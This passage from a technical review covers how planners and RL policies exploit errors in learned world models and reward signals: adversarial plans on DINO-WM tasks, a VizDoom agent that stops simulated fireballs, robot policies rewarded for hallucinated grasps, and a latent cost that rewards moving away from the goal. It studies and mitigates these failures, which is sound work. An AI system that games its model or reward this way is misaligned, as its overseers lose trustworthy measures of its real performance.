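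RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) trains several $Q$ functions and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state:

$$r+\gamma\min_{i} Q_i\big(s',\pi(s')\big).$$

No data forces the functions to agree at edge-of-reach states, so their minimum tends to be low there. They nearly agree at well-trained states, so taking the minimum changes little. RAVL usually needs 10 functions. With learned models, it roughly matched MOBILE on D4RL without penalizing model uncertainty.

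Longer rollouts should also help because they leave fewer states at the edge, although Fan and Ramadge's analysis favours short rollouts to limit model error. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* uses long rollouts and stops them only when uncertainty passes a threshold. The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was below 0.6 in 5 of its 18 set-ups. The paper argues that a low correlation matters less for a cutoff than for a penalty at every step, because a cutoff only has to catch the severe errors.

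### What remains of the explanation by model error

The results with the true dynamics are consistent with MOPO's guarantee. Yu and colleagues prove that the penalised return is a lower bound on the true return, and they assume that the planner finds the best policy in the penalised model. With truncated rollouts and a learned value function, the planner can fail to find that policy even if the model is perfect.

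The experiments undermine the usual account of why penalties work. Without a penalty, the learned values on D4RL rose beyond $10^{10}$. Values that large would require rewards of about $10^8$ per step at $\gamma = 0.99$. In three examples, however, the average rewards in the learned model were 4.89, 2.37 and 3.96, no higher than the real ones (5.01, 2.44 and 3.96), so the planner was not collecting huge false rewards in the model. Sims and colleagues conclude that the penalties help mainly by accident, because uncertainty tends to be high far from the data, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie. MOPO's penalty correlated positively but modestly with the disagreement among RAVL's $Q$ functions (0.49, 0.43 and 0.27 on three datasets).

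They extend the conclusion to all methods with such penalties, including MOReL. But their experiment used an agent that learns a $Q$ function from short rollouts, whereas Kidambi and colleagues improved MOReL's policy with natural policy gradient. MOReL as published may therefore fail differently or not at all.

The conclusion also applies mainly to benchmarks with accurate models. Sims and colleagues describe model error as a separate problem that could matter more elsewhere, and their results on camera images support this, since RAVL worked better there with an uncertainty penalty than without one. Their mechanism also doesn't explain Talvitie's results in Shooter, because the planner there uses no learned value function.

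### How well uncertainty estimates find the errors

If model error matters, a penalty helps only if the uncertainty estimate is high where the model is wrong. Researchers disagree about how often this is true. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) states that prediction error away from the data is typically highly correlated with uncertainty about the model. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance.

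*Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) adapts MOPO to train a policy for ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, from recorded data, using the world model's ensemble disagreement as the reward penalty. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, rebuilt the world model and found that disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with actual error over 100-step rollouts. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), an earlier report from the same project, found that disagreement still tracked error after controlling for the difficulty of each rollout and the number of steps.

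However, the uncertainty estimates were far too small. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate. In the delivery example, the bridge would still rank as riskier than the road with an estimate of 0.2, but its penalised return would be 6.3 and the robot would take it. Tripling $\lambda$ would correct the choice, but an offline agent can't easily find the right factor because it can't try out the resulting policies. Singh also found that rescaling the uncertainty separately for each rollout length fixed only part of the problem.

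The ranking can fail too, especially away from the training data. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) studies models that predict compressed descriptions of camera images. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.68 when the actions came from a policy for the task, but only 0.03 when they were random. The estimate was therefore uninformative outside familiar behaviour, where an offline planner needs it most.

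Long rollouts can make a wrong prediction look safe. Berger and colleagues found that rollouts in Dreamer's type of model drift towards familiar states, and they also measured the disagreement among five networks during these rollouts. The disagreement was a good guide to the error of a single step, but it fell as the rollouts approached familiar states, even though the predictions had already diverged from reality. In a model that works directly with body measurements, by contrast, a rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable and its uncertainty stayed high. They therefore warn against assuming that a method that works for body measurements will also work for compressed images.

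As in CartPole, even a perfect estimate of the error's size would not be enough. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) constructs a case in which the model's transition error is as large as possible but the model still gives every policy its correct value, because only the first action affects the reward. MOPO would penalise that error heavily for no benefit.

A penalty can also miss errors in an important part of the model. In the ANYmal system, one network predicts the robot's next state and trains on its own rollouts, while another predicts foot contacts and falls and trains only on real states. Singh points out that a fall counts in a rollout only if the second network predicts it. The penalty measures disagreement about the next state, so it doesn't cover falls that the second network misses.

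## Latent world models: plans that get worse as the search gets longer

The longer a planner searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that scores well only because the model is wrong. Penalties for uncertainty should keep the planner away from such plans. Experiments with latent world models have measured how often planners find them, and on some tasks the planner would have done much better if it had stopped searching earlier.

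### Planning towards a picture of the goal

A latent world model predicts compressed descriptions of images instead of the images themselves. An encoder turns each camera image into a set of numbers, the latent state. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The planner applies the predictor repeatedly to make a rollout.

Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, used an existing image encoder, DINOv2, without changing it. They trained only the predictor, on recorded trajectories, to match the latent state of the next image. The recordings contain no rewards. To set a task, the user supplies an image of the goal. If $z_g$ is the latent state of that image and $\hat z_H$ the last state of the rollout, the planner looks for the action sequence $a$ with the lowest predicted cost:

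$$\hat c(a)=\|\hat z_H-z_g\|^2 .$$

This squared distance is the cost function. It stays fixed, and a new task needs only a new goal image.

### The cross-entropy method

The standard planner for these models is the cross-entropy method. With the settings released for DINO-WM, it works as follows.

1. Start with a normal distribution over action sequences.
2. Draw 300 sequences from it.
3. Roll out each sequence in the model and compute its predicted cost.
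4. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
5. Refit the mean and spread of the distribution to those 30.
6. Return to step 2. After 30 iterations, output the mean as the plan.

DINO-WM predicts one latent state for each block of five actions, and a plan has five blocks, or 25 actions. One search scores 9,000 sequences with five predictions each, for a total of 45,000 predictions.

Researchers had considered this planner fairly robust to model error. Zhou and colleagues found that it outperformed gradient descent on the same objective. Agrawal and colleagues found almost no gap between its results in the model and in the simulator, but they measured this only on a maze task.

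### Lower predicted cost, fewer solved problems

Tian, Wen and Li ran the planner's current plan in the simulator after every iteration (*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, preprint, November 2026). In the Wall task, an agent must go through a door into another room. With DINO-WM, the success rate on 148 problems peaked at 0.56 after 11 iterations, then fell to 0.39 after 30 and 0.28 after 60. The predicted cost, a distance measured on the model's prediction, kept falling throughout. The true cost, which is the same distance measured on the image the simulator reaches, rose after iteration 11.

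Success declined much less on two tasks with another released model, LeWM. On Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, success fell from a peak of 0.68 to 0.64 after 30 iterations. On TwoRoom, another navigation task, it fell from 0.80 to 0.77.

Tian and colleagues call a plan *adversarial* if the model predicts that it will reach the goal but it fails when executed. The name comes from image classification, where an adversarial example is an input optimised until a classifier confidently gives a wrong answer. A planner's *adversarial rate* is the share of problems that its final plan fails, counting only problems that its plan solved at some iteration. They measured this rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. MPPI, the other planner in the table, also samples action sequences repeatedly, but it weights them by their scores.

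| Task | World model | Planner | Adversarial rate | Problems lost by the final plan, out of those solved at some iteration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 68% | 75 of 111 |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 52% | 64 of 122 |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 47% | 64 of 137 |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 32% | 35 of 110 |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 17% | 25 of 151 |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 16% | 25 of 152 |
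| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 14% | 15 of 104 |
| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 8% | 15 of 178 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 7% | 12 of 165 |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 7% | 13 of 185 |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 6% | 3 of 48 |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 46 |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0% | 0 of 50 |

The 0 per cent for PointMaze agrees with Agrawal and colleagues, who measured their gap on that task. Their result does not hold on Wall, even with the same model and planner.

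The adversarial rate can exaggerate the damage from a long search. On Wall, the planner solved 122 problems at some iteration but only about 83 at its best single iteration, so many plans must have worked briefly at different times. Some of the 64 lost problems may come from plans that switched between narrowly succeeding and narrowly failing. Such plans affect the success curve less, and on Wall that curve falls steeply.

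### Why a longer search selects errors

*CriticJEPA* (2026) splits the predicted cost of a plan into its true cost and the model's optimism $\epsilon$:

$$\hat c(a)=c(a)-\epsilon(a).$$

A plan can have a low predicted cost because its true cost is low or because the model greatly underestimates that cost. The planner ranks plans only by predicted cost, which is the true cost minus the underestimate, so it selects for both low true cost and large underestimates.

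Suppose one random plan in 3,000 fails in reality but scores better in the model than any working plan. A planner that tries 300 random plans has about a 10 per cent chance of drawing one, and with 9,000 plans the chance rises to 95 per cent. If the cross-entropy method keeps such a plan, it shifts its sampling distribution towards that plan, which makes similar plans more likely in later iterations. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) likewise attributes the problem to errors that are rare in the training data but that the search concentrates on.

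The planner also ranks its candidates less accurately as the search continues. Early on, some sequences take the agent towards the door and others take it into a corner, so their true costs differ greatly and moderate model errors rarely change the order. Later, the remaining candidates are similar, and errors account for more of the differences between their predicted costs. Tian and colleagues tested this by executing 50 candidates from an iteration on Wall. On average, 85 per cent of a difference in predicted cost carried over to the true cost at iteration 10, and 44 per cent did at iteration 20.

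Plans can still get worse as the search gets longer when the model's average prediction error is low. *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) points out that the model is trained to match recorded futures, but planning depends on correctly ranking possible futures, most of which never happened.

A planner that follows gradients increases the optimism more directly. When it changes the actions to lower $\hat c$, part of the drop comes from lowering $c$ and part from raising $\epsilon$. *CriticJEPA* tracked such a planner from 720 starting states for up to 90 steps. The predicted error kept dropping while the optimism nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

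### Faulty position labels

The training data for Wall has an unusual flaw. The model receives the agent's stored position as well as the image, and Tian and colleagues found that the agent moves two units per unit of action in the images but only one in the stored positions. The model learned both rates and still had a normal validation loss. A plan that moves the agent 10 units according to the model's position values therefore moves it 20 units in the simulator, and the failing plans contain actions that are too large.

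Fine-tuning the model on positions corrected with the simulator reduced its adversarial rate with the cross-entropy method from 52 to 5 per cent and raised its success from 0.39 to 0.82. On a subset of 50 problems, the same fine-tuning reached a success of 0.42 with the original labels and 0.84 with the corrected ones. Since the extra training was the same in both cases, errors in the original labels explain most of the failure.

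This makes Wall weaker evidence about world models in general, because few datasets are likely to contain an error this simple and this large. It is still instructive, since neither the validation loss nor a short search would have revealed the flaw. The faulty labels in Wall cannot explain the rates of 16 per cent on Cube and 47 per cent on Reacher, a task with a jointed arm. Tian and colleagues traced the cause only for Wall.

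### Why the prediction does not reveal the failure

In Shooter, a person could have spotted the malformed explosion on the screen, but here the predicted final state usually looks normal. For all but one of the adversarial plans on Wall and 95 per cent of those on Cube, the predicted state was as close to the training data as a real image is. The model predicts a state that can occur, but the planned actions don't lead there.

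Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could separate failing plans from working ones, using only problems that an earlier iteration had solved. They measured how well each score did this on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the last predicted state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
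| Best score based on the size of the actions | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The planner has already optimised every final plan to end near the goal in the model. Working and failing plans therefore have similar predicted costs and final states, which makes them hard to distinguish with these scores.

Limiting actions to the range of the training data raised success on Wall from 0.39 to 0.52, because failing plans there often use larger actions than the data contain. The same limit lowered success from 0.64 to 0.61 on Cube and from 0.77 to 0.70 on TwoRoom. On Cube, only 3 per cent of the actions were out of range without the limit, and the failing plans mostly combine ordinary actions into a sequence that the model mispredicts.

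Training the cost function on the model's own states, as Talvitie did in Shooter, would not help much either, because the predicted final state is much the same whether the plan works or fails.

A more successful detector evaluates transitions instead of single states. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) trained a network on real transitions to measure how far a predicted state is from any state reachable from the previous one. Its score for detecting wrong predictions was as high as 0.80 on two navigation tasks with DINO-WM. However, they did not design it to judge plans selected by a long search, so the result is not directly comparable with the table.

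Alrasheed and colleagues distinguish states that no action could produce from states that are reachable, but not with the action taken. Their detector addresses only the first. They also derived a score for the second, based on whether the action explains the transition, but it added little in their tests. Tian and colleagues' repair relies on this kind of score and works well on Wall. The results may differ because a long search picks out exactly the plans whose actions and predicted states don't match.

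### The round-trip check

The *round-trip check* uses an inverse-dynamics network to estimate the actions between consecutive predicted latent states, then compares these estimates with the planned actions. Tian and colleagues trained the network on real transitions from the world model's training data.

The network estimates only the sum of the five actions in a block. An agent that moves 1 step right, then 3, then stays still three times ends up in the same place as one that moves 3 steps, then 1, then stays still three times. The states before and after the block are enough to work out the total of 4, but not the order. A network trained to estimate the individual actions would have to guess an average, and working plans would then receive a penalty for differing from it. On TwoRoom, the network explained 96 per cent of the variation in the sums, while a version that estimated individual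 actions did no better than always predicting the mean.

Let $s(a_t)$ be the planned sum for block $t$ and $g$ the inverse-dynamics network. The planner then minimises

$$\hat c(a)+\lambda\, r(a),\qquad r(a)=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\big\|g(\hat z_t,\hat z_{t+1})-s(a_t)\big\|^2 ,$$

where $H$ is the number of blocks. The weight $\lambda$ adjusts to the spread of the two terms among the current candidates.

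Suppose a working plan has a predicted cost of 1.0 and a mismatch $r$ of 0.1, and a failing plan has a predicted cost of 0.5 and a mismatch of 0.9. Without the check, the planner chooses the failing plan. With $\lambda = 1$, the totals are 1.1 and 1.4, so it chooses the working one. The check only has to add more to the failing plan's cost than the model's error removed. It doesn't have to identify every failing plan.

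The table shows the success rates with the cross-entropy method. With replanning, the agent executes part or all of a plan, observes where it is and plans again.

| Task | One plan, no check | One plan, with check | Replanning, no check | Replanning, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.39 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Cube | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| TwoRoom | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

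On Wall, the check lowered the adversarial rate to 10 per cent without correcting the labels. With MPPI and the JEPA-WM model, it raised success on Wall from 0.56 to 0.94. The network took 4.5 minutes to train for Wall and 15 for Cube, and the check increased planning time by 0.2 per cent on Wall and 3.1 per cent on Cube.

Stopping early was less effective than the check. Even at the best iteration, chosen with hindsight, the planner without the check reached only 0.56 on Wall and 0.68 on Cube. A penalty for disagreement among five predictors, similar to MOPO's, reached 0.61 on Wall. The faulty labels may explain why the penalty fell short of the check, since predictors trained on the same wrong positions would tend to make the same wrong predictions.

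The check assumes that the actions in a block add up, which is roughly true for moving through a room but not for the torques on an arm's joints. On Reacher, success rose only from 0.37 to 0.41, although the adversarial rate there was 47 per cent.

Where the planner already worked well, the check brought no significant gain and sometimes lowered the success rate, which fell from 1.00 to 0.92 on PointMaze with DINO-WM and from 0.67 to 0.52 on PushT with JEPA-WM. Tian and colleagues therefore recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems and using the check only if the rate is high. Measuring the rate requires running many plans in a simulator or in the real environment.

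A longer search can still find plans that pass the check but fail. When Tian and colleagues doubled the iterations to 60, the success rate on Wall with the check fell from 0.76 to 0.65. The inverse-dynamics network is also a learned model, so the planner may exploit its errors too.

The results come from a single preprint, and all the tasks are simulated. But they cover three released models and two planners, and the largest gains are far too big to be due to chance.

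### Search that fails with an accurate model

Longer search can also do harm when the dynamics model is not the main problem. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, ICML 2026) attributes the harm to a learned value function.

In the first example, the model and the value function are both perfect. An agent has to take the same action, out of ten, at every step along a chain, and any other action ends its chances of a reward. A search that draws 1,000 random sequences of three actions finds a good one with probability 0.63. With sequences of ten actions, the probability falls to one in ten million. The planner doesn't find the good plan here, whereas on Wall it finds a good plan and then replaces it. An agent that followed the perfect value function one step at a time would succeed.

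Their experiments compare two learning systems with similar models. TD-MPC2 plans by search, while MR.Q normally acts with a learned policy and uses its model only to learn representations. The search adds the rewards predicted for the next three steps to a learned estimate of the value of everything afterwards. The two dynamics models had comparable errors over those three steps, but search improved TD-MPC2 on most tasks in the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, and made MR.Q worse on every task they compared.

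Chang and colleagues trace the harm to a mismatch in training. When MR.Q acts by search, the search chooses the actions in the data, but the value function still learns by evaluating the learned policy's actions. The data no longer cover those actions well, so some value estimates are too high and little corrects them. Edge-of-reach states in offline control cause a similar problem.

Their remedy resembles RAVL and uses ten value functions, but it also uses the lowest estimate during the search. The table gives average scores, which can be compared only within a row.

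| Benchmark | MR.Q without search | MR.Q with search | With search and the minimum of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym | 1.46 | 0.67 | 1.54 |
| DeepMind Control Suite | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| HumanoidBench, no hands | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| HumanoidBench, with hands | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

The last column includes a few smaller changes, but reducing the ten value functions to two lowered scores by 0.63 points on Gym and 0.40 on HumanoidBench with hands. Overestimation therefore accounts for much of the harm. Correcting it does not make search better everywhere, since MR.Q without search still scored slightly higher on the Control Suite.

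### Model error or value error

Errors in the dynamics model are the better explanation for the failures on Wall, because correcting the model's training labels removed most of the failures. Value overestimation can't explain them, since the planner there scores plans by a fixed distance measure and uses no learned value function.

MR.Q's lost performance probably came from the value function, since taking the minimum of ten value estimates restored most of it. But the low average dynamics error that Chang and colleagues measured does not rule out model exploitation. The validation loss on Wall was normal too. Replacing MR.Q's learned dynamics with the simulator during the search would better distinguish the two causes.

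The two explanations are compatible. A planner selects plans whose scores are too high, whatever the source of the error. In a three-step search, most of the score can come from the value function, so its errors matter most. When the planner searches over 25 actions and scores each plan by a fixed distance at the end, the score depends only on the predicted final state. Training a policy in imagination also favors behavior whose scores are too high, but it does so throughout training.

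The fixed distance can also be a poor measure of progress toward the goal. Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, examined a reproduction of LeWM on TwoRoom and found that the predictor was still fairly accurate 75 steps ahead, three times the planning horizon. But the squared latent distance correlated only 0.43 with the real distance to the goal. Beyond about 120 units, it decreased as the real distance grew, so moving away from the goal could lower the cost. This is closer to reward hacking than to model exploitation, since a perfect predictor would not correct it.

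Tian and colleagues' counts for TwoRoom fit this account. The cross-entropy method never solved 35 of the 200 problems. It solved another 12 at an earlier iteration, but its final plan failed on them. On Wall, the corresponding counts were 26 and 64. A poor cost function may therefore matter more on TwoRoom than on Wall, though the unsolved problems could have other causes.

### Replanning

Frequent replanning limits the damage from a bad plan because the agent starts each new search from a real observation. On Wall, the released procedure also stops each search after ten iterations, just before the success rate begins to fall. The first plan solved 54 per cent of the problems without the check, and a second plan raised this to 88 per cent.

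Benchmarks usually report only the result with replanning, which can hide how often a single search fails. Replanning is also less useful when the agent can't recover, for example if the arm has dropped the cube out of reach.

Starting a planner from its previous solution may lengthen the search. *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) reports that the planner then effectively spends more iterations on each action, and that this made it exploit model errors more.

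### Penalising unfamiliar trajectories

Boney and colleagues' remedy is to penalise plans that look unlike past experience. They train a denoising autoencoder, a network that removes artificial noise from recorded states and actions. It changes familiar trajectories little and unfamiliar ones more. The planner then maximises

$$G-\alpha\sum_\tau \|g(x_\tau)-x_\tau\|^2,$$

where $G$ is the predicted return under a known reward function, $x_\tau$ is a short stretch of the planned trajectory, $g(x_\tau)$ is its denoised version and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty.

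They tried this on a simulated chemical reactor, where the planner had to raise production from 100 to 130 kmol per hour by adjusting three valves. The model had trained on about half a million time steps. After 10,000 gradient steps of planning without the penalty, the plan moved the valves abruptly and broke the pressure limit in the simulator, although the model had predicted a good outcome. With the penalty, production reached the target in about ten hours, much faster than with the conventional controller.

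In half cheetah, the simulated runner, the penalty raised the average return of the cross-entropy method from 10,955 to 12,967, though the standard deviations were large, at about 3,000. Planning by gradient descent failed completely without the penalty and reached 12,796 with it.

The penalty discourages exploration. Agents trained with it from the start learned quickly but stopped improving after about ten episodes, and ended below the best results of the method they started from. The penalty also depends on failing plans being unfamiliar. The round-trip check can catch a plan made of familiar actions and states if the actions don't match the states.

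### Fine-tuning on adversarial inputs

Agrawal and colleagues change the model instead of the planner's objective. Their adaptation of DAgger collects new data, whereas their more successful method alters the recorded data. For each recorded latent state $z_t$, action $a_t$ and next state $z_{t+1}$, it trains the predictor $f$ on

$$\min_f\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta_z,\,\delta_a}\big\|f(z_t+\delta_z,\;a_t+\delta_a)-z_{t+1}\big\|^2\Big],$$

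where $\delta_z$ and $\delta_a$ are small changes with a fixed maximum size. The method approximates the worst changes with a single gradient step, so it costs about twice as many gradient computations as ordinary training.

Like data aggregation (DAgger), adversarial fine-tuning trains the model on inputs outside the original recordings and leaves the cost function fixed. But DAgger executes the planner's actions and records what happens, while adversarial fine-tuning runs neither the planner nor the environment and keeps the old next state as the target for the changed input. If a push of strength 1 moved a block 10 centimetres, the model also learns that a push of 1.05 moves it 10 centimetres, which is slightly wrong.

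The altered examples therefore can't teach the model what happens far from the data, but they do make its predictions less sensitive to small changes in the input. This removes many of the false minima where a gradient planner gets stuck. Data from the DAgger-style method barely changed these minima. The altered inputs must stay close to the originals, because large changes to the latent state made planning worse.

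Adversarial fine-tuning also raised the gradient planner's success on Reacher from 42 to 76 per cent, in addition to its gains on the three tasks shared with the DAgger-style method. The cross-entropy method with the original model reached 66 per cent on Reacher. Across the tasks, the gradient planner matched or came close to the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time. Each result comes from only 50 trajectories, and the agent replanned after every block, so the tests don't show whether a single long search by the cross-entropy method would still exploit errors in the fine-tuned model.

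## Policies trained inside generated worlds: reward for events that did not happen

A replanning agent soon discards each plan, including the bad ones. Another approach is to train a policy inside the model over thousands of rollouts and then let it act without planning. In the real environment, the policy still acts on whatever it learned from the model's errors.

### Monsters that stop shooting

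Ha and Schmidhuber (*World Models*, 2018) trained a policy inside a generated version of Take Cover, a scenario in VizDoom, which is a research version of the video game Doom. Monsters across the room throw fireballs, and the agent can move left, move right or stay put. It earns a reward of 1 for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute). The task counts as solved if the agent averages more than 750 steps over 100 games.

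The world model consists of two networks trained on 10,000 games of random play. One compresses each image into 64 numbers. The other predicts a probability distribution for the next 64 numbers and the probability that the agent dies. The policy is a linear function with only 1,088 parameters. An evolutionary algorithm tested many versions of it inside the model and favoured those that survived longest.

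In early experiments, the policy found movements that kept the model's monsters from firing at all in some rollouts. If a fireball began to form, the agent made it vanish by moving in a particular way. No movement does this in the real game. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells the case as an example of an agent optimising against a neural network's quirks.

The reward function correctly gave the agent 1 for each step it survived, but in the learned model the agent survived steps that it would not have survived in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the policy also receives the prediction network's internal memory as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory. This makes it easier to find actions that push the model into situations that were not in its training data.

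The policy could also exploit the rule for deaths. A rollout ends only if the predicted probability of death exceeds 50 per cent, a cutoff that proved more stable than drawing deaths at random. If the model predicted a 40 per cent chance of death at each of five steps, random draws would kill the agent 92 per cent of the time, but with the cutoff it would always survive. Ha and Schmidhuber do not report whether the policy exploited this.

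### Why more noise helped

Their remedy was to make the model more random. The model represents the next state as a weighted mixture of several options, and a *temperature* $\tau$ controls how it samples from them. Usually, the sampler raises each weight to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales them to add up to 1. A temperature below 1 makes the most likely option even more likely, and a temperature above 1 shifts probability toward the others.

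Suppose the option in which a monster fires has a weight of 0.01. At a temperature of 0.5, that weight falls to about 0.0001, so most games would end before a monster fired. At 1.15, it rises to 0.018.

Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy at each of five temperatures and tested each one in the real game. The table gives the average number of steps survived and the spread between games.

| Temperature | Score in the model | Score in the real game |
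|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |

At 0.10 the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy could survive to the end without a trick. Evolution therefore had no basis for choosing between policies, and the resulting policy did no better than random play.

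At higher temperatures, fireballs move less predictably and the agent sometimes dies for no visible reason. A trick that relies on the model responding in one particular way then fails more often, while dodging remains useful. The conference version of the paper, *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018), adds that an agent that survives in the noisier model can do well in the real game, which is less noisy. Too much noise makes the model too hard to learn in, which explains the lower score at a temperature of 1.30.

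The extra noise makes the model less realistic, and Ha and Schmidhuber describe the temperature as a trade-off between realism and exploitability. Finding the right setting takes trials in the real game. The temperature with the highest score in the model, 0.10, had the lowest score in the real game.

### How a robot learns from a hallucinated success

Recent systems apply the same idea to robots. A *vision-language-action model* is a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Engineers usually train it to imitate demonstrations, so it is limited by what the demonstrations contain. Reinforcement learning can take it further but requires more trials than is practical on a real robot. Several groups therefore run the trials in a world model that generates video or latent states:

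1. The policy receives the latest image and outputs a short sequence of actions.
2. The world model generates the images that should follow.
3. A success classifier gives a reward of 1 if the generated images appear to show the completed task, and 0 otherwise.
4. The first three steps repeat until the rollout succeeds or runs out of time.
5. The training algorithm compares a group of rollouts and makes the actions in the better ones more likely.

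The last step is often group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It gives each rollout an *advantage*, calculated by subtracting the group's average reward from the rollout's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup, and a group contains eight rollouts. In one, the gripper closes around the cup and lifts it. In another, the gripper closes just beside the cup, but the world model shows the cup rising with it. The other six fail. The classifier detects a lifted cup in the first two and gives each a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.46, so those two rollouts each have an advantage of 1.6, and the six failures each have an advantage of −0.5.

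The policy is now more likely to grasp beside the cup, so later groups will contain more of these rollouts. If all eight rollouts in a group "succeed" this way, every advantage is zero and the rewards no longer correct the policy. Training in the VizDoom model at a temperature of 0.10 had the same problem.

The classifier labels the image correctly, since a lifted cup means success. The error is that the robot's actions would not have lifted the cup. As with the failing plans on Wall, the image can still look normal.

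### Shorter rollouts and a second round of data

In *WoVR*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) define hallucination as a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. They assume that the world model will hallucinate and try to limit the damage in three ways.

The first is a more stable world model. They adapted Wan2.2, a video generator with about 5 billion parameters, to predict the next frames from the robot's actions. The model always receives the first frame of the episode and the four most recent frames, which keeps the scene from drifting. During training, they added slight noise to the recent frames to prepare the model for its own imperfect output. Without the fixed first frame, a standard measure of the difference between generated and real video rose from 73 to 124 over 512 frames.

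The second is *keyframe-initialised rollouts*. In a rollout from the beginning of a task, the world model has to predict the whole approach before the robot touches anything, and its errors may have built up by then. WoVR therefore starts some rollouts from recorded frames shortly before the point where the original policy tends to fail, so the model has to make far fewer predictions before the decisive contact. The researchers choose one such point for each task.

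The third is an update to the world model, which they call PACE. They train the first version on 1,500 trajectories from the original policy, then improve the policy inside it. The improved policy collects another 1,000 trajectories, which they use to refine the world model before training continues. This resembles a single round of DAgger. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed repeating such a cycle for harder tasks, though they needed only one pass for Take Cover.

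Most tests use LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of robot manipulation that stands in for the real environment. The table gives average success rates over four suites of ten tasks each. WMPO is an earlier system that also trains the policy in a world model but lacks these safeguards. The three reinforcement learning methods each had 2,500 benchmark trajectories per suite.

| Training | Starting from one demonstration per task | Starting from all demonstrations |
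|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 40.5% | 88.1% |
| Reinforcement learning in the benchmark | 44.6% | 89.7% |
| WMPO | 50.9% | 92.4% |
| WoVR | 69.5% | 96.0% |

The difference is clearest on the suite with the longest tasks. Starting from one demonstration per task, WMPO left the success rate at 13.8 per cent, while WoVR raised it to 35.8 per cent.

The researchers also tested the system's parts separately on two suites, where the original policy succeeded 50.0 per cent of the time. Reinforcement learning in a world model trained on only the first 1,500 trajectories raised this to 75.8 per cent. Adding 1,000 trajectories from the original policy raised it to 77.5 per cent, while adding 1,000 from the improved policy instead raised it to 82.5 per cent. Which policy collected the data therefore mattered, as Ross and Bagnell's analysis would predict. Without keyframe starts, the full system reached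 79.7 per cent.

The training curves show the policy earning reward for successes that would not have happened. Before the update, its success rate in the world model could keep rising while its benchmark success rate lagged behind. The two rates were closer after the update.

Jiang and colleagues tested three tasks per arm on physical robots, with 30 trials per task. On a Franka arm, the average success rate rose from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent, compared with 64.5 per cent for WMPO. On the less precise AgileX Piper, it rose from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent, compared with 18.9 per cent for WMPO. That is 26 successes out of 90 against WMPO's 17, a difference that could be due to chance.

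The success classifier is a small image network trained on labelled success states. It gives a reward when its predicted probability of success is at least 0.5. Replacing it with a vision-language model that grades progress from 0 to 10 made the policy learn faster at first, but the final policy was about as good and rollouts took about three times as long.

### Paying less for doubtful successes

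*HaWMPO* builds on WoVR but freezes the world model during reinforcement learning. It multiplies the reward by $1-\alpha H$ to discount hallucinated stretches of a rollout. To train the estimator of $H$, the researchers ran the world model on recorded actions from successful and failed trajectories, eight frames at a time, and compared the generated frames with the recorded ones. The comparison combines similarity in visual features, depth and motion with a score for image quality. Once trained, the estimator needs only the generated frames, the actions and two reference images.

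In a test on 50 stretches of video, people judged 18 to be hallucinated. The estimator separated these from the rest with a score of 0.94, where 0.5 is chance. Image quality alone scored 0.31, so the hallucinated stretches tended to look better than the faithful ones. *HaWMPO* advises against judging hallucination by image quality, although image quality makes up a quarter of the score that the estimator learns to predict.

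In the cup example, suppose $H$ is 0.8 for the false success and 0.1 for the real one. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the value used in most of the experiments, the rewards are 0.76 and 0.97, and the advantages are 1.3 and 1.9. The policy still learns to grasp beside the cup, but more slowly. With $\alpha = 1$, the false success has an advantage of 0.2, so it has little influence on the policy.
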